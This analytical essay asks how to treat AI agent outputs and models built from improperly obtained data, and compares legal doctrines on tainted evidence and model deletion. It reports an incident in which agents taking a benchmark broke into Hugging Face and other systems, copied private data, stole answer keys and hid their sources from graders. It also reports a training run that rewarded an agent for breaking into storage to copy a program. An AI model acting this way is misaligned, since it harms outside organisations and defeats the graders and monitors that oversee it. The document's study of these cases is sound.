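The incident is unusually direct evidence of what agents may do when they expect a grader to exclude improperly obtained answers. Expecting exclusion did not deter them from using improper inputs, but it gave some of them a reason to hide their sources and prolonged the attack. This resembles the uniformed New York officers' suspicious reports after *Mapp* more than the Narcotics Bureau's fall in arrests.

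However, the conditions were bad for deterrence. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. As the earlier calculation showed, full exclusion deters much less when the proper route rarely works. Here that route had almost no chance of working, so exclusion could have deterred misuse only if detection was almost certain.

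The evidence is also limited by the lack of a comparison group of agents that expected no check. METR and Redwood had so many long transcripts that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents' behavior also varied. Some read the message board and declined to join, and one wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "clearly unethical".

Some critics blame the test. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes David Spies, who argues that ExploitGym's designers knew its tasks had unintended solutions and, instead of removing them, added an AI judge to reject them. According to the blog, an agent that sees two ways to attack a program may not know which is allowed and might prefer to steal the answer key rather than guess, though agents had some warning because the instructions told them to use the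 intended method.

This criticism applies to any rule that excludes results after the fact without making clear beforehand what is allowed. An expense agent that loses credit for using "inappropriate" records, but has no list of them, could learn to make its sources look appropriate. A list of permitted folders would avoid that problem.

OpenAI now plans to use more graders that assess how an agent did a task, and to reward agents for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent with an impossible task could then earn credit without cheating. The expense company could similarly let its agent answer "cannot tell from the receipt and the ledger" without losing marks.

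Ordinary safeguards may matter more than either change. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's software and instructions. It also found that its existing system for monitoring models' reasoning, which had not been running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

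### What OpenAI did with the results

The agents had found previously unknown security faults in Artifactory, a program that OpenAI used to supply them with software packages. OpenAI reported the faults to the developer, JFrog, and helped it reproduce them and check the fixes. OpenAI did the same with faults its models found during the later review.

OpenAI therefore kept these tainted outputs, but used them to protect people. If it had discarded the findings, other organisations that run the same program would have remained exposed to anyone else who discovered the faults. Holmes's principle that improperly acquired evidence should not be used at all would give a bad result here. The Canadian test would probably allow this use, because the public benefits greatly and reporting a fault takes nothing more from the companies the agents attacked.

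OpenAI treated the research model much more strictly. By 23 July it had shut down all work with that family of models and locked their weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. OpenAI says it encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access. These steps took the model out of use but, unlike deletion, preserved it as evidence.

On 29 July, six days after reporting that the shutdown was complete, staff discovered and shut down another version from the same family. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, remained available to customers with its normal safeguards.

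OpenAI withdrew the research model because of its behaviour, not because it had been built from stolen data. But the model had been trained partly on tainted results that nobody had discarded. During training, one agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high reward. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that such rewards may have reinforced the behaviour behind the incident.

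The OpenAI report shows that agents probed systems outside their tasks increasingly often during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. This is consistent with the experiments in which models learned to cheat when cheating earned reward. It doesn't prove that those rewards caused the attack, because the model was also trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. A developer that finds a tainted result in training should remove its reward before it shapes the next model. Once a model is trained, the developer may have to withdraw it entirely, as OpenAI did.

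### What became of the data

The agents also copied private data. The Record noted that OpenAI did not at first say what the agents had accessed. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said it was still checking whether the breach affected customers or partners.

According to OpenAI's August report, the agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and some internal data. They also copied a private archive of test material, encrypted it, and posted it in a public dataset. A GPT-5.6 agent copied rows from another private dataset into a public one.

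OpenAI's staff saved a copy of the files that agents had left publicly accessible on another company's storage service, then removed them from the service. Investigators need a copy to establish what the agents took, but every copy they keep prolongs the intrusion. It makes sense to keep one sealed copy, record who can open it, and set a date to destroy it. It is less clear what happened to the other copies of the private data.

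The expense company would face the same problem on a smaller scale. Erasing every trace of the medical file immediately would stop the company from checking which other claims the file had affected, but if it kept the agent's full transcript indefinitely, anyone with access to the logs could read about the hospital stay. It could move the transcript to restricted storage until the overseer decides what to do with the flag, then delete the medical details and keep only a note that the agent opened the file.

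Anthropic later said it had found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also found a small number of cases where its agents had used publicly exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. The agents had only read from two of these accounts, and OpenAI said it was notifying the services directly. The October notice from India's CERT-In described further cases.

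Public accounts of these cases contain much more detail about how the agents gained access than about what happened to the information afterwards. People whose records an agent has read need to know whether anyone used the results, whether copies remain, and whether a developer has trained a model on the agent's transcripts.

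## Orders against products built from unlawful data

Deleting data that a developer had no right to use doesn't change a model already trained on it, so some regulators have ordered companies to destroy the model as well. Such a deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, is the closest official equivalent of discarding a tainted output, except that the company loses a whole product.

### The Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders

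The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law, including the ban on deceiving people about what happens to their data. It issued its first deletion order in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, which had reportedly built psychological profiles of voters for political campaigns. According to *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, by the legal scholar Christina Lee (2025), the company collected profile information on more than 50 million Facebook users through an app that recorded users' Facebook IDs despite assurances that it collected nothing identifiable.

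The company had to destroy the data and any work product, including algorithms and equations, "that originated, in whole or in part," from it. Margot Kaminski quotes the clause in a 2025 review for the online law journal Jotwell. The FTC also gave the company ten days to provide a sworn list of everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything derived from it.

This wording is broader than even the but-for test that the Supreme Court rejected in *Wong Sun*. A company must delete a model that originated "in part" from unlawful data, even if it could have built an equally good one without that data. An overseer who applied the same wording to the expense agent would discard the flag even if all 20 clean re-runs produced it again.

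Lee counts at least nine later settlements with a deletion clause by early 2025. Three of them show how the remedy developed:

- **Everalbum (2021)** ran a photo storage app and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Its website implied that face recognition was optional, but until April 2019 most users could not turn it off. The FTC required it to delete face data from users who had not consented, along with any models developed even partly from users' biometric information.
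- **WW (2022)**, formerly Weight Watchers, owned a weight-tracking service for children as young as eight. According to the FTC, the service collected their data without proper notice to parents or verifiable consent. WW had to destroy the data from accounts that still lacked consent, and any models built with children's data.
- **Rite Aid (2023)**, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition from two outside vendors to spot suspected shoplifters. It had to stop using the technology for five years, delete the photos and videos, and delete any models derived from them.

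The Rite Aid order was the first to rest on how a company had used a system rather than on unlawful data collection. At one point, the system matched a Black woman to a database entry for "a white lady with blonde hair". The FTC's order was also the first to make a company tell outside recipients of the data to delete their own models. Lee notes that it is unclear what happens if those recipients refuse, since they never signed the settlement.

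None of these companies challenged the FTC's authority in court. Cambridge Analytica had already shut down and did not oppose the first order, and all the later orders came from settlements. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter argued that the authority comes from the agency's power to order relief "reasonably tailored" to a violation.

### Destruction as one option among several

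European regulators have more discretion. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board issued Opinion 28/2024 on AI models and personal data. As Lee describes the opinion, a national regulator that finds a developer processed personal data unlawfully may order the developer to erase the model itself, depending on the circumstances.

That is a better starting point for an overseer than the FTC's clause, because the overseer first decides whether the agent used the medical file improperly, then separately chooses a response that suits the case. The drawback, as with Canada's test for excluding evidence, is that two sensible regulators might choose different responses.

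In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator fined KakaoPay and Apple Pay for sending data on about 40 million KakaoPay users to Alipay without proper consent. Alipay had used the data to build a model that predicted which users were likely to have too little money in their accounts. The regulator ordered Alipay to destroy the model.

American courts have less experience with the remedy. In 2022, Texas asked a court to make Meta destroy any algorithm it had trained on unlawfully captured face data, but the settlement did not require this. Getty Images and The New York Times have both asked courts to order the destruction of AI models in copyright cases. The Copyright Act gives courts a clearer basis for such orders, because it lets them order the destruction of articles used to make unlawful copies.

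### How far intellectual property law reaches

Intellectual property law has dealt with a similar problem for much longer. A researcher might use a patented microscope without permission and discover a new drug. The drug doesn't infringe the microscope patent, but the researcher might never have found it without the infringement. *The Fruit of the Poisonous Tree in IP Law* (Lemley, 2017) examines whether the patent owner has any claim to the drug.

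Under patent law, courts won't ban a final product that lacks an element of the patented invention, even if its maker used the invention to develop it. But they may allow the patent owner a royalty based on the product's value. In *Monsanto v. DuPont*, a jury awarded Monsanto $1 billion because DuPont had used its patented soybeans in research, although DuPont had not yet sold any resulting product.

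Copyright law is more lenient still. Someone who copies a work while making a new one can generally sell the new work if the final version contains none of the protected material. A mapmaker may even use a rival's map to check the accuracy of an independently made one. By analogy, if the expense agent had flagged the dinner from the receipt and opened the medical file only to check, the company could keep the flag. The analogy doesn't excuse the check itself, because medical confidentiality is meant to protect the fact that someone was in hospital, while copyright doesn't protect the facts on a map.

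Trade secret law is the main exception. In *Smith v. Dravo Corp.*, a company learned another firm's secrets while negotiating to buy that firm, then entered the market itself. It used the firm's confidential patent applications to change its own product to avoid infringement. The court still held the company liable because the secrets had given it a commercial advantage. The law also covers knowledge of which approaches fail, even though a product that avoids those approaches contains none of the secret.

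Lemley thinks courts should consider two factors, and perhaps a third, before extending a remedy to a later product. The first is how much the infringer added. If the researcher did years of original work on the drug, banning it would deprive the public of something valuable and give the microscope's owner control over someone else's invention. The second is whether the infringement was deliberate, because it is hard to deter accidents without also deterring legitimate business. The possible third factor is whether the infringement is hard to detect.

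People often infringe patents without knowing it, in products that anyone can buy and inspect. Misuse of a trade secret requires at least negligence and usually happens out of sight. Largely for these reasons, Lemley would by default treat later products as tainted if they derive from a misused trade secret, but not if they derive from patent or copyright infringement. Even for trade secrets, he would no longer treat a later product as tainted once it differs enough from what the company took.

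The expense flag is closer to a stolen trade secret than to a drug found with a borrowed microscope. The agent added little to what it read in the medical file, and the access shows up only in the company's logs. The company may not have acted deliberately, but it was at least careless with the credential. The case for keeping the agent's work would be much stronger if it had read one restricted record while producing a 200-page engineering design.

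### Removing only the head start

Trade secret law also has a remedy that ends after a fixed time. Lemley gives the example of Anne, who needs two years to bring a secret idea to market, when the product will reveal the secret to everyone. Benjamin steals it after one year. Without the theft, he would have learned the idea a year later. A court can therefore issue a "head-start injunction" that keeps him off the market for one year, after which he may compete like anyone else.

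In *K-2 Ski Co. v. Head Ski Co.*, the court set the ban to last as long as Head would have needed to develop its ski without the stolen secrets, either independently or by taking apart K-2's product. In another case the ban lasted five months. Some courts have made such bans permanent, which Lemley thinks goes too far. If the infringer is already selling, a court may order it to pay a royalty instead of imposing a ban.

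A head-start injunction applies the strict version of the same-position argument in *Nix*. In the expense case, the overseer would withhold the flag until Wednesday's reconciliation. Similarly, a regulator could suspend use of a model for as long as the developer would have needed to collect the same data with consent.

The remedy requires a lawful route whose duration someone can estimate. Many of the people whose data Cambridge Analytica took might never have agreed to political profiling, in which case no waiting period would have been long enough. No waiting period is long enough for the hospital record either, because the employee's medical history remains confidential, whereas Anne's secret becomes public when her product goes on sale. If the company waits until Wednesday, it may use the result of its reconciliation, but never the contents of the file.

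### Presuming that derived models are tainted

A developer can also use one model's outputs to train another. After several generations, the newest model may produce nothing that resembles the books used to train the first, and an author would struggle to prove any connection. In *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, Mukherjee and Chang propose shifting the burden of proof to address this.

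Their presumption would apply only after a court had ruled that a developer infringed copyright in training the first model. Their example is ROSS Intelligence, which used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to build a competing search tool. A trial court rejected ROSS's fair-use defence in 2025, and an appeals court also ruled against the company in September 2026, as The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

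The author would then have to show that a later model is "principally derived" from the infringing one. It would be enough to show that the developer started from the first model's weights, merged them into the new model, or trained the new model to imitate the first, or that a material share of the new training data came from the first model's outputs. If a large model consists of separate expert modules, a court could treat only some of them as tainted.

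After that, the burden of proof would shift to the developer. It could rebut the presumption by proving an independent lineage with tamper-evident lists of training data, licences, and a record of how each version of the model led to the next. It could also prove that it has removed the taint, either by retraining from scratch on lawful data or by using "unlearning" methods that remove the first model's influence. Mukherjee and Chang want independent audits of any removal, with the test procedure registered in advance. They would treat statistical tests for traces of the old data only as supporting evidence, because these tests can give wrong results.

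If the developer fails, the court could disable the tainted modules, impose a head-start injunction or order a royalty. It would order destruction only in exceptional cases, such as wilful and continued infringement or taint that nobody can remove.

Mukherjee and Chang say that Lemley's three factors are unworkable for long chains of models, because it is hard to identify anyone's intent, detect infringement or measure what each source contributed. Their point about detection is weaker than the others, because Lemley treats difficulty of detection as a reason to extend a remedy. On that factor, his test would support their presumption.

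The presumption suits agents' stored memories. Suppose an agent that has read medical files writes a set of rules for spotting suspicious claims, and the next year's agent follows those rules without opening any medical files. An employee could not prove where the rules came from, but the company could if it kept proper records. The company should have to show that the rules came from permitted data, or delete them and have an agent without access to the files write new ones.

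### When destruction takes too much

Wilf-Townsend (2024), in *Ordering Model Deletion*, argues that destroying a model would often be disproportionate, for example in The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. He calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, since any amount of unlawful data is grounds for destroying the whole model. He would instead ask how much of the model's value came from that data. If the share was small, a court could still order destruction after considering the developer's fault, the hardship on each side, and whether a milder remedy would work.

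Lee similarly considers what would have happened without the violation. If training GPT-4 on Shakespeare had been illegal, its developer would still have built GPT-4, and most users would hardly have noticed the difference. It makes more sense to compare the model with a version trained without Shakespeare than with no model at all. But a small amount of data can supply most of a product's value. Thomson Reuters refined its legal assistant, which is based on GPT-4, with about 30,000 legal questions, a tiny amount compared with GPT-4's training data. If the company had obtained those questions unlawfully, Lee thinks destroying the assistant might be justified.

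An invented example shows how large the difference can be. A general-purpose model earns $10 million a month, and 2% of that depends on unlawful data. Retraining without the data would cost $60 million and take the model off the market for three months. A small face-recognition model earns $200,000 a month and could not exist without unlawful photos.

| Over the next two years | General-purpose model | Face-recognition model |
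|---|---|---|
| Earnings that depend on the unlawful data | $4.8 million | $4.8 million |
| Loss if the regulator orders deletion now | $94.2 million | $4.8 million |

The unlawful data is worth the same to both developers, but deletion costs the first almost 20 times what the data would bring in, because it also has to rebuild everything it made lawfully. Deletion costs the second developer exactly what it would have gained from the data in future. A sensible order would require the first developer to give up the $4.8 million and leave the data out of its next planned model.

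Kaminski sees a practical problem with any test based on value. Deletion is attractive partly because nobody has to put a price on a privacy violation, and that advantage is lost if a court must first work out that the data accounts for 2% of earnings. The developer is also best able to estimate the figure and has an incentive to understate it. Borrowing Mukherjee and Chang's shift in the burden of proof would help, because a developer who wanted to avoid deletion would then have to show how little the data contributed.

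Another criticism is that destroying a model may not address the harm. Lee argues that Rite Aid's main failings were human. The company put the system mostly in stores where white people were not the largest group in the area, and staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Deleting models built from the stores' footage would not correct either failing. The deletion also had little effect on Rite Aid, because the company bought its technology from others and did not build models as a business. The five-year ban and the rules on monitoring later systems were more relevant to these failings.

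Deletion can also penalize the wrong people. If a supplier collects data illegally and assures a developer that it was lawfully collected, the developer loses its model while the supplier loses nothing. If many businesses have built services on that model, they lose those services too. Under ordinary restitution law, an innocent person who benefits from someone else's wrong generally owes the smallest available amount, but destroying a widely used model would impose something closer to the largest.

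### Why fines were not enough

Supporters of deletion reply that earlier penalties let companies keep what they had gained. When the FTC settled with Everalbum, commissioner Rohit Chopra called the deletion requirement an "important course correction". According to the JOLT Digest, he contrasted it with earlier cases in which Google paid $170 million over children's data and Facebook paid $5 billion over deceptive privacy settings. Neither had to give up the algorithms it had improved with the data. He said Everalbum was forfeiting "the fruits of its deception", according to the World Privacy Forum, a research group that also supported the order.

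The argument shows that a regulator should take away the gain, but not that it must destroy the model to do so. A large enough fine would have the same deterrent effect. We can't tell from its size alone whether Facebook's fine was large enough, because that depends on what the algorithms were worth.

In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled that one of the FTC's main enforcement powers did not let it recover past profits. Wilf-Townsend argues that the FTC can still order deletion under that power, because deletion governs future conduct and involves no payment. Kaminski suspects that the commissioners promoted deletion partly to replace the tool they had lost.

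Deletion also stops a model from revealing personal details or reproducing images from its training data, which a fine cannot do. It can work even against a company with no money. A bankruptcy trustee controlled Cambridge Analytica when the FTC decided its case, so a fine would have deterred nobody there, but the deletion order could at least discourage anyone from reusing its models.

A regulator that only wants to stop a model's use can have the model locked away, as OpenAI did with its research model after the Hugging Face attack. The decision can then be reversed if it was mistaken, but someone has to guard the copy.

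### When the product is a single output

Most objections to destroying a model are much weaker when the tainted product is one agent output. If the medical file was in the expense agent's memory from claim 37 onwards, an overseer who applied the FTC's "in whole or in part" wording would discard 364 results. If a re-run costs 50 cents a claim, replacing them all costs $182, which is probably less than paying someone to work out which results are safe to keep.

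Re-running also solves much of the valuation problem that worries Kaminski. A developer might have to retrain a large model without the unlawful data to learn exactly what that data added, but an overseer can learn what the medical file added to a flag by running the agent 20 times. Discarding a result straight away also seldom hurts outsiders, because nobody has built anything on it yet.

The low cost also weakens deterrence. Deletion orders deter developers partly because retraining is expensive. A company that loses only $182 each time someone catches its agent in the medical files has little reason to restrict the credential, so the overseer would need a separate penalty to deter it. And as with Rite Aid, discarding the product doesn't correct the conduct.

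Some single outputs are hard to discard. A warning about a dangerous combination of drugs may be needed within the hour, and an engineering design may have taken the agent weeks. Lemley's first factor helps with the design because the more the agent added from permitted sources, the stronger the case for removing only the part that relied on improperly used data. Someone should act on the drug warning at once and deal with the breach separately.

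Discarding a flag also gets harder with time. The company may use this month's flags to train a model next year, and that model may then help set the limits the company applies to every claim. The company would then have to choose, like a developer under a deletion order, between destroying something valuable and keeping the benefit of the breach. An overseer who can't decide immediately should at least keep the flag out of training data and stored memory until they do, so that it can still be removed with almost no loss.
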